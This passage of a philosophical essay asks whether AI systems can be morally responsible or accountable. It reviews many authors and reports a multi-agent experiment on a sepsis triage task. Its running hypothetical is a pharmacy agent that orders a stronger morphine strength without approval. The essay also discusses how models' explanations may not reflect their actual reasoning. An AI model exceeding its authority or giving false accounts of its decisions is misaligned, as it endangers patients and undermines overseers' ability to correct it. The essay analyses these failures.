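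Courtenage's argument needs the difference between people and machines to be one of degree, and Courtenage largely accepts this. The paper cites the philosopher Michael Garnett, who argues that although everyone is influenced by others, such as educators, people can have enough freedom to be responsible for themselves if that influence is weak enough. Courtenage allows that a machine might also be responsible if its design were loose enough. The paper's example is an imagined robot whose makers give it a general definition of happiness and the goal of making people happy by being happy itself, then leave it to learn how. But the paper doesn't say how loose the design would have to be.

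A typical product and a typical child do seem to differ in relevant ways. A vendor builds a product to do a job and would consider it defective if it took up a different one, whereas most parents expect their children to want things that nobody planned. When an upbringing is as controlling as a design, people are more willing to excuse the person it produces, as Wolf did with JoJo. So perhaps we already apply something like Courtenage's threshold to humans.

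Machines that learn are harder to classify. X knew exactly what Y was supposed to want, but the pharmacy vendor presumably never wanted its agent to put early delivery before a matching strength. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves note that programmers are often surprised by what their programs do after learning. This makes a learning system less like a manipulator's victim, but it doesn't make the system free. A child's bad temper may surprise her parents even though she didn't choose it. Y also had wishes of his own before X interfered with them. A new machine has no earlier wishes for its designers to override, and in this respect it is more like a newborn baby than like Y.

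Even if the objection from origins is sound, it can't support Véliz's claim about feeling, because it would apply to a machine that felt pain if engineers had fixed its values, but not to a moral zombie that had learned its values growing up in a family.

### Programs in 2021 and language models since

Véliz makes some claims about any possible zombie and others about the algorithms of her time, such as programs that play chess, filter spam or assess job candidates. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it one way or another, and that algorithms can't assess the goals people give them. Her example is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by picking out people who live in very poor areas and have shown an interest in payday loans online. The software never wonders whether it's right to prey on these people, and it can't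 decide to quit. Such claims about algorithms could stop being true without affecting her view that valuing requires feeling.

Older descriptions of machine behaviour no longer fit the most widely used systems. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, explains that earlier writers on artificial moral agents usually had in mind programs with explicit rules, whereas large language models learn patterns from vast amounts of data. A model may change its plan when a user objects, without anyone reprogramming it, and it may also refuse a task. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, accepts that language models hold back from helping with harmful aims but denies that this shows any moral intention, because the constraints came from outside. This objection concerns where the constraints came from, so it would apply equally to a model that had feelings.

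Lu proposes that an AI system would have an ethics of its own if it could work out moral principles for itself, intend to follow them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu doesn't require consciousness for this, but leaves open whether full moral responsibility requires it. Lu asserts that current language models don't do any moral reasoning, because they produce apparent moral judgments by predicting the next token, roughly the next piece of a word, and can't derive principles for themselves. Lu doesn't test this, and the explanation fits badly with another part of the paper, which credits AlphaGo, a program that beat top human players at Go, with insight into the game even though it only calculates which move is most likely to win. If calculating odds can amount to insight into Go, predicting text might amount to moral reasoning, and finding out whether it does would require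 looking at what the models can do.

Brophy assumes that language models are not moral agents and asks whether they behave reliably enough for people to use them where morality is at stake. In a demonstration, ChatGPT-4o worked through moral problems that a driverless public bus might face, and Brophy found the results impressive. They suggest that a model can have some of the abilities on Hills's list, such as giving an explanation in its own words. It is harder to tell whether the considerations in the explanation influenced the decision. Brophy cites 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues as showing that a model's explanation of a correct answer may not reflect how the model reached that answer. The same doubt applies to the pharmacy agent's log.

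Semler's requirement that decisions change with the reasons suggests a better test. Researchers could give a model the morphine shortage case many times, changing one fact each time. If the model orders the concentrated vials when someone has warned the nurses and refuses when nobody has, and if the colour of the box makes no difference, the danger to patients is probably affecting its decision. The researchers could also argue with the model, sometimes giving good reasons and sometimes just insisting. A model that gave way equally often either way would be responding to pressure rather than reasons. If it gave way only to good reasons, Véliz's remark about persuading algorithms would be false of that model. She could still deny that it valued anything, since a moral zombie would pass the same test.

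## Is there a kind of accountability that needs no moral agency?

Even if Véliz is right that a system that feels nothing can never act for a moral reason, the hospital would still want to assign work to a program that orders drugs and sometimes makes mistakes, find out what it did and correct it. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) argues that something without mental states can still be morally accountable for what it does, provided we distinguish accountability from responsibility.

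### Agents at a chosen level of description

Floridi and Sanders hold that whether something is an agent depends on how closely the observer looks. Anyone who describes a thing picks out some features and ignores the rest. A car's owner may care about its alarm and where it is parked overnight, and a mechanic about the engine and the paint. Floridi and Sanders call such a set of observable features a level of abstraction. At a given level, an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Interactive means that it and its surroundings can act on each other. Autonomous means that it can change its state without anything outside prompting the change. Adaptable means that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn.

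One of their examples is Menace, Donald Michie's matchbox machine for playing noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position on the board and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose Menace's move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads for the moves that led to it, and after a win adds more beads for the winning moves, so losing moves become less likely. Someone who watches one game sees a player that interacts and moves unpredictably but doesn't learn. Over a long series of games Menace visibly improves, and at that level it meets all three conditions for being an agent. But someone who can also look inside the boxes sees only beads being added and removed by a fixed procedure, so at that level Menace isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

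The pharmacy agent's status would vary in the same way. Staff who watch its orders for some months, and notice that it has learned to avoid an unreliable wholesaler, are dealing with an agent. An engineer who can see everything inside the program may not be. Floridi and Sanders deny that the choice of level is arbitrary, because some levels suit a purpose better than others, and for software whose users can't inspect the code they favour a level that hides it. Their answer is still awkward, because if the vendor published the code, the agent might cease to be accountable while ordering drugs exactly as before. A pharmacist might also cease to be accountable if we had a complete enough description of her brain. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to show differences between computers and human moral agents. It also asks whether a program that rewrites itself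 could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it, a question it describes Floridi and Sanders as neglecting.

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as any agent that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, each watching over a hospital patient and adjusting the treatment as results come in. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a program, but an observer who sees only this behavior can't tell which is which, so Floridi and Sanders count both as moral agents.

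They define good and evil agents by a threshold. People choose a function *f*, which turns the observable features into a number, and a tolerance *t*. The agent is good if *f* never rises above *t*, and evil if it ever does. For a spam filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For the pharmacy agent, it could be the number of unapproved changes of strength, with *t* set at zero. The morphine order would then make the agent evil, though an engineer would call it out of specification. People make all the moral judgments when they choose *f* and *t*.

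For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is morally accountable for any good or evil of which it is the source. To be responsible as well, it would need the right intentional states, and they agree that it would be ridiculous to blame software. Their terms are easily confused with Watson's and Shoemaker's, because Floridi and Sanders use "responsibility" for roughly what Watson and Shoemaker call accountability. Their own "moral accountability" requires much less. Their definition of a moral agent is also undemanding, since such an agent need not act for moral reasons or be open to blame.

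### Dogs, Oedipus and storms

Floridi and Sanders accuse their critics of confusing two steps, identifying a moral agent and evaluating it as responsible. Véliz replies that the two steps can't be separated, because being a moral agent means being an appropriate target of praise or blame.

Three examples support Floridi and Sanders. Parents tell a small child that hitting was wrong before they consider the child responsible. A search dog saves lives while thinking it is playing a game. Oedipus kills his father without recognizing him. In each case we can identify the source of the good or harm without blaming anyone. But Oedipus is a normal adult with an excuse, in Strawson's sense, and he is responsible for many other things, so he is not a model for an agent that is never responsible for anything. Parents correct a child partly because she will become responsible later. It seems enough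 to say that the dog saved someone. Véliz seems right that "moral agent" is the wrong name for such cases. But if Floridi and Sanders spoke of "sources of good and harm" instead, her objection would no longer apply, and they could still recommend monitoring and repairing faulty software.

Floridi and Sanders face a harder problem, because storms also cause harm. They introduced their three conditions for agency to exclude things like earthquakes, but one of their examples of an agent is SmartPaint, which changes its electrical properties when the structure beneath it vibrates dangerously. If paint can qualify at a suitable level of abstraction, perhaps a hurricane can too. It exchanges heat with the sea, changes course for no visible reason, and behaves differently after crossing land. Floridi and Sanders could choose a level that excludes hurricanes, but they would be choosing it because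 they already knew that hurricanes aren't agents.

A more obvious difference between the pharmacy agent and a hurricane is that people can give the agent a job, ask it what happened, and get it to do better next time. A party can also be accountable for a harm without being its source. Because of her position, the head of pharmacy may have to explain the morphine order to the hospital's board, even though she was on holiday when the agent placed it.

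### Quasi-responsibility and virtual responsibility

In *Responsible computers?* (2006), Bernd Stahl starts from the purpose of holding someone responsible. People link a subject (who is responsible) to an object (what they are responsible for) and attach a sanction, in order to bring about a socially desirable result. The subject must usually have caused the outcome, had some power over it, known what was happening, and acted freely and intentionally. Some philosophers also require emotions. Stahl treats these conditions as requirements for the practice to work, since a threat deters only someone who can understand and fear it. Computers fail most of them. But if holding a computer responsible in some weaker sense would still do good, Stahl sees no need to wait until philosophers agree about agency. He calls this weaker sense quasi-responsibility, which keeps the subject, object, sanction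 and social aim but drops all the conditions about what the subject is like.

Stahl's example is a multinational company's planning system, so large and complex that people can rarely trace what it does to individuals. If the system did damage, a court could hold it quasi-responsible and forbid its use without first working out which programmer or manager was at fault. Stahl accepts that people would feel the effects, and he doesn't mean to excuse them. But a regulator can already recall a faulty heart valve without calling the valve quasi-responsible, and it isn't obvious what the term adds for software. Stahl also begins by pointing out that "responsibility" comes from "response" and that a responsible party must be able to answer, but he drops this requirement for the planning system, which doesn't have to answer anybody.

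Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, keeps the conditions for responsibility but asks only that a system appear to meet them. He argues that we never see into one another's minds. Even a court deciding whether a defendant acted freely has to rely on how the defendant appears and on a reconstruction of the crime. If a robot seemed free, rational, self-conscious and morally sensitive, as people do, we would be justified in holding it virtually responsible, whatever was happening inside it. Blame would be virtual too, and the robot would only have to appear unhappy about being blamed. Coeckelbergh thought that no robot of the time came close, and that until one did, people should blame the users and designers.

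A moral zombie would pass this test by definition. The pharmacy agent, which communicates through order forms and a log, would fail it. The vendor could improve its chances by giving it a remorseful voice, which would make it seem more responsible without changing any of its orders. Coeckelbergh says that some perceptions of others are more adequate than others. But if the adequate ones are those that still hold after we examine how the system behaves in other situations, we are assessing its abilities, and the voice shouldn't matter.

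### Owing someone an account

In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Those who failed could face trial, with penalties that included exile and death. An estate's steward answered instead to an auditor, who checked whether his books were accurate. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) takes both examples from Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein, historians of accountability. In both, one party has a task or some power and must explain to another party how it carried out the task or used the power. Political scientists often call the first party the actor and the second the forum.

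Scholars agree on little beyond this. One review that Cranefield and Oren cite found 113 conceptions of accountability in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. Many scholars do accept a division of accountability into three phases, which Cranefield and Oren take from the political scientist Thomas Schillemans. First the actor reports on its conduct, then the forum asks questions and the actor defends itself, and finally the forum reaches a judgment and decides on consequences. The forum can impose a sanction, but it can also have the actor correct the error or change how it works to prevent a recurrence.

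Computer scientists usually treat AI as something for people to trace and audit. Cranefield and Oren ask instead what a software agent would need in order to take part in accountability itself. It would have to work out which of its tasks it must account for, and to whom, then plan accordingly and decide what information to keep. When the forum called on it, it would have to report, answer further questions and point out mitigating circumstances, and afterwards build any corrections into its plans. It should also be able to demand accounts from others, as the pharmacy agent might from a wholesaler that keeps sending the wrong boxes.

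In *Criteria for a theory of functional responsibility for AI as sociotechnical systems*, Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero (2026) deny that AI systems have moral properties of their own, so they place responsibility in the whole system of software and the people who design, check, buy and use it. Their criteria require, among other things, that functional responsibility be measurable, be divisible among the contributors, and not depend on treating them as moral agents. They also adapt an idea philosophers call tracing. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when it crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to when he started drinking. Di Stasio and colleagues trace responsibility through functions instead of through time, asking what each contributor supplied to which others and what each did with what it received. This requires the software to leave a record from which others can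 reconstruct its part.

### The pharmacy agent before a committee

If the hospital appoints a committee as the forum, the committee will lack a clear standard for judging the order, apart from a general expectation that stock should be safe to use. The agent had a budget and a list of approved products, but nobody had told it before the order that only a pharmacist could approve a change of strength. The committee can add that rule now, but doing so won't show that the agent broke a rule when it placed the order.

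The agent does better at reporting. Its log gives three reasons for the order, but the committee would also want to know which products the agent passed over and whether it compared their concentrations. Tracing by function would help, because the log is consistent with two faults that need different repairs. Perhaps the wholesaler's catalogue listed the concentration and the agent never read that field, or perhaps the agent read the field but gave concentration less weight than early delivery.

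Then the committee asks whether the agent would have ordered the strong vials if the usual ones had been due an hour later. A program that only writes log entries can't answer, so staff would have to rerun it with different delivery times. An agent built on a language model will produce an answer. It may also make the fair point that the hospital put both strengths on one approved list. The committee can check this without trusting the agent.

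Finally, the committee rules that the agent may not change a drug's strength without approval. If the agent applies this rule to a case the committee never mentioned, such as a fluid that comes premixed in two concentrations, it has responded to the correction much as a human actor would. If an engineer has to write a new line of code for every drug, the engineer is the one responding to the correction. The hospital can test all of these abilities, and most of them have no obvious connection with experience. Giving an answer is the doubtful one, because the agent's answer may have little to do with why it placed the order.

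### When the explanation isn't the cause

There is some evidence that language models can sometimes report on their own workings. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes research by Lindsey, who inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and measured the effect on what the model reported about itself. The models had a limited ability to notice such changes, but it was highly unreliable and varied with the context.

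The pharmacy agent might explain that the wards would have run out of morphine by morning, and tests might then show that the wards' stocks don't affect what it orders. The committee would still have an account of a kind, but not the true record that the steward's auditor wanted. Auditors who receive false books from a treasurer can reject them because they have receipts to compare them with. The committee needs something similar, such as the results of rerunning the agent. Without it, a false explanation could be worse than none, because staff would raise the wards' stock levels and leave the agent's preference for early delivery unchanged.

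The Athenian assembly wanted a justification, and the standard for that is less clear. If an official defended a decision with reasons that occurred to her only afterwards, the assembly could still ask whether they were good reasons and hold her to them next time. Suppose that, after giving its explanation, the agent stopped ordering stronger vials when the wards had plenty. The explanation would still be a false account of the earlier order, but it would work somewhat like a promise. If the next shortage brought a similar order and a completely different explanation, the committee would learn to disregard what the agent told it.

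Fenoglio would deny that even the consistent agent had committed itself to anything. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, Fenoglio describes conversation as a practice in which people keep track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to claim. People assess a language model's output within this practice, but the model makes no commitments, so accountability stays with the people. No improvement in the model's abilities would change this, because a speaker can make commitments only if others can challenge and sanction it, and if it bears the consequences when they withdraw an entitlement. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in that position. An agent that lost its authority to order drugs because its explanations kept turning out false would have lost an entitlement in a plain sense, but it is harder to say whether the agent would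 bear the loss or only the hospital would.

If Fenoglio is right, the agent supplies evidence, and whoever signs the report to the patient's family gives the account. The committee could still do nearly everything described above and would only have to stop treating the agent's explanation as the hospital's answer.

### Naming a safety lead

Besides responding to mistakes, functional accountability includes assigning duties beforehand, and there is experimental evidence on this. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis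 cases. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Meeting the safety target meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between that target and the cost limit.

Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program and couldn't message one another. The researchers tested five Anthropic models, running most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two models.

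Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. Having the manager name one coder as safety lead was more effective. The lead had the job of making sure the finished program met the safety goal and the authority to change any file. This worked well with three models and unevenly with the other two. The most reliable set-up combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager spelled out the safety requirements for everyone.

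To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data from the task, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. This resembles what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which bystanders at an emergency each leave it to someone else to help. Across all five models, naming a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points over an ordinary team. Once the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, only about 6 points remained. The document added about 15 points, but these behaviours explained almost none of that gain, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts. This kind of statistical analysis can't prove causation, and the model reading the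 transcripts knew how each run had turned out, although it had to quote evidence for its labels.

In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance increasing readership against limiting misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 3 points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 with the other models. Combining the lead and the document was again the most reliable remedy, but the lead alone helped inconsistently. Diffusion of responsibility clearly accounted for part of the gap with only one model. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, and the researchers gave one agent authority over the team on ethical matters. With Opus 4.1, the team's proposals then scored higher on ethics than a single agent's.

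The sepsis task suggests that role responsibility can work in systems that may not be moral agents. A sceptic will reply that the safety lead was only following instructions, and in one sense it must have been, since the researchers created the role purely by giving instructions. But some instructions worked much better than others. In another version of the task, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, even in another coder's part. This didn't reliably close the gap, so being told "you are responsible" was not enough. It seems to have mattered that one agent had the job to itself. Organisations create roles partly for this reason. In the morphine case, the pharmacist was supposed to check deliveries, but nobody had the job of making sure that ordering, shelving and drawing up still fitted together.

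The researchers could test whether the language of responsibility adds anything by giving one coder a plain task, such as running the finished program on the patient records and repairing whatever fails, without calling it a lead or mentioning responsibility. If that worked equally well, a clear division of labour would be enough. The experiment also had no forum that could ask the safety lead to explain itself afterwards or take away its authority when patients went untreated, so the results concern only the assigning of duties. Someone who thinks that a duty always brings the possibility of blame can still insist that the lead had only a target rather than a duty. The hospital could appoint a safety lead without settling that disagreement, but it would still need to decide who explains a failure to the patient's family.

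## Does holding something responsible make it responsible?

Suppose the pharmacy's staff work alongside the ordering agent for ten years. They question it after mistakes and narrow its authority when its answers turn out false. Gradually, and without deciding to, some of them start to resent it for careless orders and to forgive it when it improves. Perhaps the agent has become responsible because the people around it treat it that way, or perhaps the staff have made a natural mistake.

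### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace this disagreement back to Strawson's 1962 lecture. Before then, philosophers commonly assumed that facts about a person settle whether others may hold her responsible. On this view, it is a mistake to blame someone who lacks the necessary capacities, such as the ability to act otherwise. Strawson, on their reading, thought instead that our practices of holding one another responsible, with their resentment and gratitude, settle who is responsible.

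Someone who thinks being responsible comes before being held responsible can still treat resentment as a fallible sign that its target is responsible. Oimann and Tollon take an example from Shoemaker. If responsibility requires a kind of moral knowledge that people with certain cognitive disabilities can't have, then blaming these people is inappropriate no matter how many others do it. For someone who thinks holding responsible comes first, resentment is more than a sign. As Watson described Strawson's view, regarding someone as responsible just is being prone to react to them in such ways.

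This seems to make responsibility depend on popular opinion. But toddlers would not become morally responsible if most people began to hold them responsible. Philosophers who explain being responsible in terms of being held responsible usually reply that a response such as resentment must also be fitting, meaning that there must be the right kind of reason to feel it. Humour seems to work the same way. Nothing could be funny if nobody had a sense of humour, but a bad joke doesn't become funny when people laugh because their boss told it. Similarly, a whole society could resent its toddlers without the resentment being fitting.

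But something has to make resentment fitting, and the most likely candidates are facts about the person resented. On Strawson's account, resentment responds to ill will or indifference and rests on a demand for regard, which a toddler can't yet meet. So capacities matter on both views, and the two sides could agree about every case while disagreeing about why capacities matter. One side holds that capacities would settle who was responsible even if nobody had ever resented anyone, while the other holds that they matter because resentment is sensitive to them. Michael McKenna takes a middle position, on which being responsible and holding responsible depend on each other and neither is more basic. Fluency in a language is roughly similar, because the speaker really has the ability, but what counts as fluent depends on how other people talk.

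Even if Strawson was right, then, the ten years of resentment at the pharmacy do not settle whether its target is responsible. We would still have to ask whether resentment fits something that feels nothing.

### Tigard and Champagne

The philosopher Daniel Tigard applies to machines the idea that holding something responsible comes before its being responsible. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he contrasts the view that responsibility is a process, in which holding is "conceptually prior" to being, with the view that it is an objective property. He says he doesn't want to side fully with either, but Oimann and Tollon place him among those who put holding first, because he treats our responsibility practices as flexible and doesn't look for a special capacity behind them.

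Tigard relies on Watson's and Shoemaker's distinctions between kinds of responsibility. If people hold one another responsible in several ways, a machine might be a suitable target for some of them and not for others. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), he accepts that we can't hold AI systems responsible in the full way we hold each other responsible, because they are not close enough to us in kind. But he thinks people can adapt some of their practices to machines, including sanctions that change what a machine does, though he notes that these are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than humans. One reason he gives for adapting these practices is that treating certain AI systems as if they were moral subjects may help people develop morally and keep caring about one another. He mentions a feature that Google added to its voice assistant to encourage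 users to say please.

Whether someone starts from being responsible or from holding responsible also affects whether they see a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon examined seven writers, and the two who believed in such gaps, Robert Sparrow and Heather Roff, both started from being responsible. They look for somebody with enough control over an autonomous weapon to be to blame for what it does, and find nobody. Tigard, who denies that there is a gap, asks how our practices should change now that such machines exist. Seven writers is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because a person who thinks that practices determine who is responsible will tend to see an apparent gap as a sign that those practices need adjusting.

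In *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, Champagne replies to Tigard that people care whether an agent really is responsible. If someone asks why we hold a man responsible, we answer that he is responsible. A man becomes a murderer when he murders someone, not when others first call him one. Our practices are supposed to track such facts, and we change them when we find that they don't. Sailors who credit an albatross with bringing good weather, for example, stop when they learn that the bird had nothing to do with the weather.

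One of Champagne's examples is a woman in Quebec who worked as a nurse for 20 years, in several departments including the operating room, before an official noticed that the age on her licence record was wrong. The health authority found no evidence that she had a nursing degree and dismissed her. Nobody identified any harm she had done, but the president of the province's order of nurses called the case very serious because the woman could have caused harm. Champagne concludes that people want a real nurse, not just someone who does what nurses do.

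They probably do, but a professional body confers the status of nurse. With different licensing rules, the same woman with the same skills might have been a real nurse. So the example shows that colleagues can be wrong for 20 years about a status that exists only because of a practice. A philosopher who explains being responsible in terms of being held responsible can accept this. But the example does count against the idea that the staff of one pharmacy could make their agent responsible just by treating it that way.

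In Champagne's other main example, which doesn't involve a conferred status, a tourist in China is arrested as a spy and asked where a secret briefcase is. He truthfully says he doesn't know, but a real spy would say the same. After a television broadcast, more than a billion people blame him. Champagne argues that if blame could make someone responsible, then by analogy it could also make the tourist know where the briefcase is, which is absurd. He thinks robots are in the tourist's position because they lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, whatever they say.

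This refutes the view that enough blame makes a person guilty, but not the more careful view that resentment must be fitting. The billion viewers blame the tourist because they believe he spied on them, and by their own standards they should stop when they learn that he didn't. The comparison with robots also depends on the assumption that robots lack the relevant mental states. If Semler is right, a sufficiently capable robot could have beliefs and intentions without any experiences, and would then differ from the tourist in the respect that matters.

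Tigard cites Champagne's remark that once a jury has found someone guilty, he is guilty and was guilty all along. Tigard takes this as a sign that Champagne, too, locates responsibility in our practices. But Champagne was assuming that the jury had followed a proper method of inquiry, and he added that any human judgment can be mistaken. We say that a wrongly convicted prisoner was innocent the whole time, even though the verdict made her legally guilty.

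Champagne also predicts that people won't change their view. He points out that *Star Trek* needed an entire episode to establish whether Data, an android, could deserve praise or blame, whereas viewers never doubted that Worf, an alien, could. Tigard answers that the great influence of Strawson's lecture shows that people can give up the objective view. However, Strawson mostly influenced philosophers, and a television series is weak evidence about what people will think after living with capable machines for decades. Champagne allows that the assumptions behind the ordinary view may be flawed, but says that anyone who wants to discard them must find the flaw and offer something better.

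### The Extension Argument

Some philosophers have tried to do this. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, reconstructs their reasoning as what he calls the Extension Argument, drawing mainly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage. He rejects it, partly because he thinks that blame aims to make people feel guilt or shame and that understanding moral reasons takes conscious experience. The argument has four premises:

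1. Highly developed unconscious agents and fully developed human beings do not differ metaphysically in any way that is relevant to moral responsibility.
2. If there is no such difference, we should decide whether to attribute moral responsibility to either of them by the overall value of the results.
3. It may turn out that attributing moral responsibility to unconscious agents has good results overall.
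4. If attributing moral responsibility to a type of being has good results overall, beings of that type are morally responsible.

It follows that unconscious agents may be morally responsible. The last two premises would establish this by themselves. The other two are meant to make the last one believable, since if the word "responsible" describes no deeper fact, usefulness may be the only basis left for applying it.

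Hage (2017), in *Theoretical foundations for the responsibility of autonomous agents*, supports denying any relevant difference between people and machines. He argues that science explains physical events by other physical events, which leaves no room for intentions or acts of will, understood as experiences, to intervene. The brain states that accompany these experiences may move our limbs, but the experiences themselves don't. It would then be odd to hold people but not machines responsible because of something that makes no difference to what either does. In Hage's view, people attribute responsibility rather than discover it, much as the law makes a daughter the owner of a house when her parent dies.

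Hage expects the reply that human beings deserve to bear the consequences of their acts because they could have acted differently. He describes a driver who causes an accident while his children are quarrelling in the back seat. We say he could have avoided it because he is a competent driver, but we can say this only if we ignore the quarrel. Given every fact about him and his situation, the crash was either bound to happen or a matter of chance, and Hage thinks the driver doesn't deserve to bear the consequences in either case. If we leave some facts out, we have already judged him responsible in choosing which ones to ignore, so his ability to avoid the crash can't independently justify that judgment. Many philosophers would dispute this. When we ask whether the driver could have braked, we may be asking whether he had a general skill, and he has that skill whether or not anyone intends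 to blame him.

In *Elbow Room* (1984), which Bernáth quotes at length, Dennett explains why we should go on holding people responsible if no deeper fact justifies it. He argues that any finite mind will sometimes make bad decisions, but that people take fewer reckless risks with the kind of person they become if we hold them responsible and make sure they know we will. He then asks why anyone would care about having the property of responsibility if it had no connection with anything society wants, which is the thought behind the premise that usefulness is enough.

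Dennett's essay on HAL, the ship's computer that kills most of the crew in the film *2001*, fits the argument less well (*Did HAL Commit Murder?*, 2020, first published in 1997). Dennett credits Deep Blue, rather than its designers, with beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, because the program found the winning moves. In the same way, we credit Kasparov's wins to him and not to the teachers who trained him. But Dennett denies that Deep Blue could be morally responsible for anything. He thinks moral responsibility requires beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires, and Deep Blue can't examine and criticise the policies by which it plays. HAL apparently can examine itself in this way, so Dennett asks whether insanity, brainwashing or duress might excuse the killings.

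All of this concerns what HAL is like rather than the effects of blaming it. The two are compatible if an agent's abilities matter because they determine whether holding it responsible could achieve anything. Scolding HAL might change its behavior, while scolding Deep Blue would not. But Dennett also calls HAL a conscious agent. By "conscious" he means, roughly, having a complex structure of beliefs and desires about one's own mental states, and he rejects the idea of experiences that exist independently of what we believe about them. He would probably deny that a system could have all of HAL's abilities and still lack consciousness in any sense that mattered.

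Hage's view is also an imperfect fit. He uses "responsible" for being the source of an act and "liable" for having to bear the consequences. He argues that machines could be legally liable, but considers it more important to explain how they could be responsible. He could do both without claiming that something is morally responsible because calling it responsible is useful. So the complete argument, with its conclusion about moral responsibility, may owe more to Bernáth than Bernáth suggests.

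### Science, intuition and consciousness

Bernáth's main objection is that supporters of the argument rely on moral intuition in some places and dismiss it in others. Most people find it plausible that consciousness matters to moral responsibility, but supporters set this intuition aside on scientific grounds. Yet they also assume that we should judge our practices by their results, and that a being is responsible if holding it responsible is useful. No experiment could show either of these moral claims, and both are more controversial than the intuition they are meant to replace. Many people think it unfair to blame someone who isn't responsible, even if the blame does some good. And when we ask whether a woman was responsible for a fire, we ask what she did before it started, not how she will behave if we blame her.

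Bernáth thinks the best reply is to trust moral intuitions and give one up only when science refutes it. Supporters could then say that science has refuted the intuition about consciousness but not the ones about results. The scientific case would have to be very strong, and it depends on consciousness having no effects at all, which Bernáth points out is disputed. Some philosophers hold that experiences have effects in a wholly physical world, and others deny that the world is wholly physical. Critics of the relevant brain experiments add that unconscious activity before a decision may only prepare for an action without settling which one the person will take.

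Bernáth also argues that Hage's reasoning would show that experiences don't exist. Hage reasons that experiences can have no effects because physics leaves no room for such effects and nobody understands how they could occur. But experiences aren't part of physics either, and nobody understands how they arise, so by the same reasoning there are none. Hage could answer that we know from our own case that experiences exist, but Bernáth says we know in the same way that they have effects. When he hits his finger with a hammer, it seems obvious that the pain makes him pull his hand away.

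This last step is doubtful. I can be sure that I am in pain without knowing what the pain does. If the injury caused both the pain and the movement, the sequence would feel the same to me, and people do sometimes pull a hand off a hot stove before it starts to hurt. So Hage could accept that experiences exist and still doubt that they have effects. Bernáth is more convincing when he warns supporters against denying experiences altogether. If nobody ever suffers or enjoys anything, it is hard to say what would make the results of a practice good or bad, and the argument depends on results being good or bad.

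Even if Hage were right that experiences have no effects, they could still be relevant to responsibility. A pain with no effects would still be bad for the person who felt it, so something can matter morally without causing anything. If blame is supposed to make a wrongdoer feel guilty, for instance, the ability to feel guilt could matter even if the feeling didn't change what he did.

Semler offers another way to support the first premise. She argues that unconscious agents could have every ability that moral agency requires. Her argument doesn't depend on the claim that experience has no effects, so it avoids Bernáth's objection, but it leaves little need for the rest of the Extension Argument. If unconscious agents had everything that makes human beings responsible, they would be responsible whether or not treating them as responsible did any good.

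### Whether anyone could find out the results

Bernáth also objects to the premise that holding unconscious agents responsible may turn out to have good results. He accepts that the results could be good, but doubts that anyone could find out whether they are. Critics of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences, often object that we can't foresee most of those consequences. Bernáth thinks this is a serious problem here, because treating machines as morally responsible would be a huge change in morality, with effects throughout ordinary life. People have held each other responsible for thousands of years, and philosophers still disagree about whether it does good. Derk Pereboom and Bruce Waller think we would be better off without blame and retributive punishment, while Saul Smilansky thinks giving up the idea of responsibility would do harm even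 if nobody is responsible. Bernáth adds that we couldn't test the effects in a laboratory and would have to study whole societies.

In its strongest form, this would count against almost any large moral reform, including many that people are now glad of. But it has less force against small changes. Srinivasan and colleagues could measure how many simulated patients went untreated with and without a safety lead, and a hospital could count wrong orders before and after it set up a committee to question its agent. These measurements would show whether a particular arrangement prevents particular mistakes, though not what happens to human morality if everyone starts to blame software.

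### Blaming someone who didn't do it

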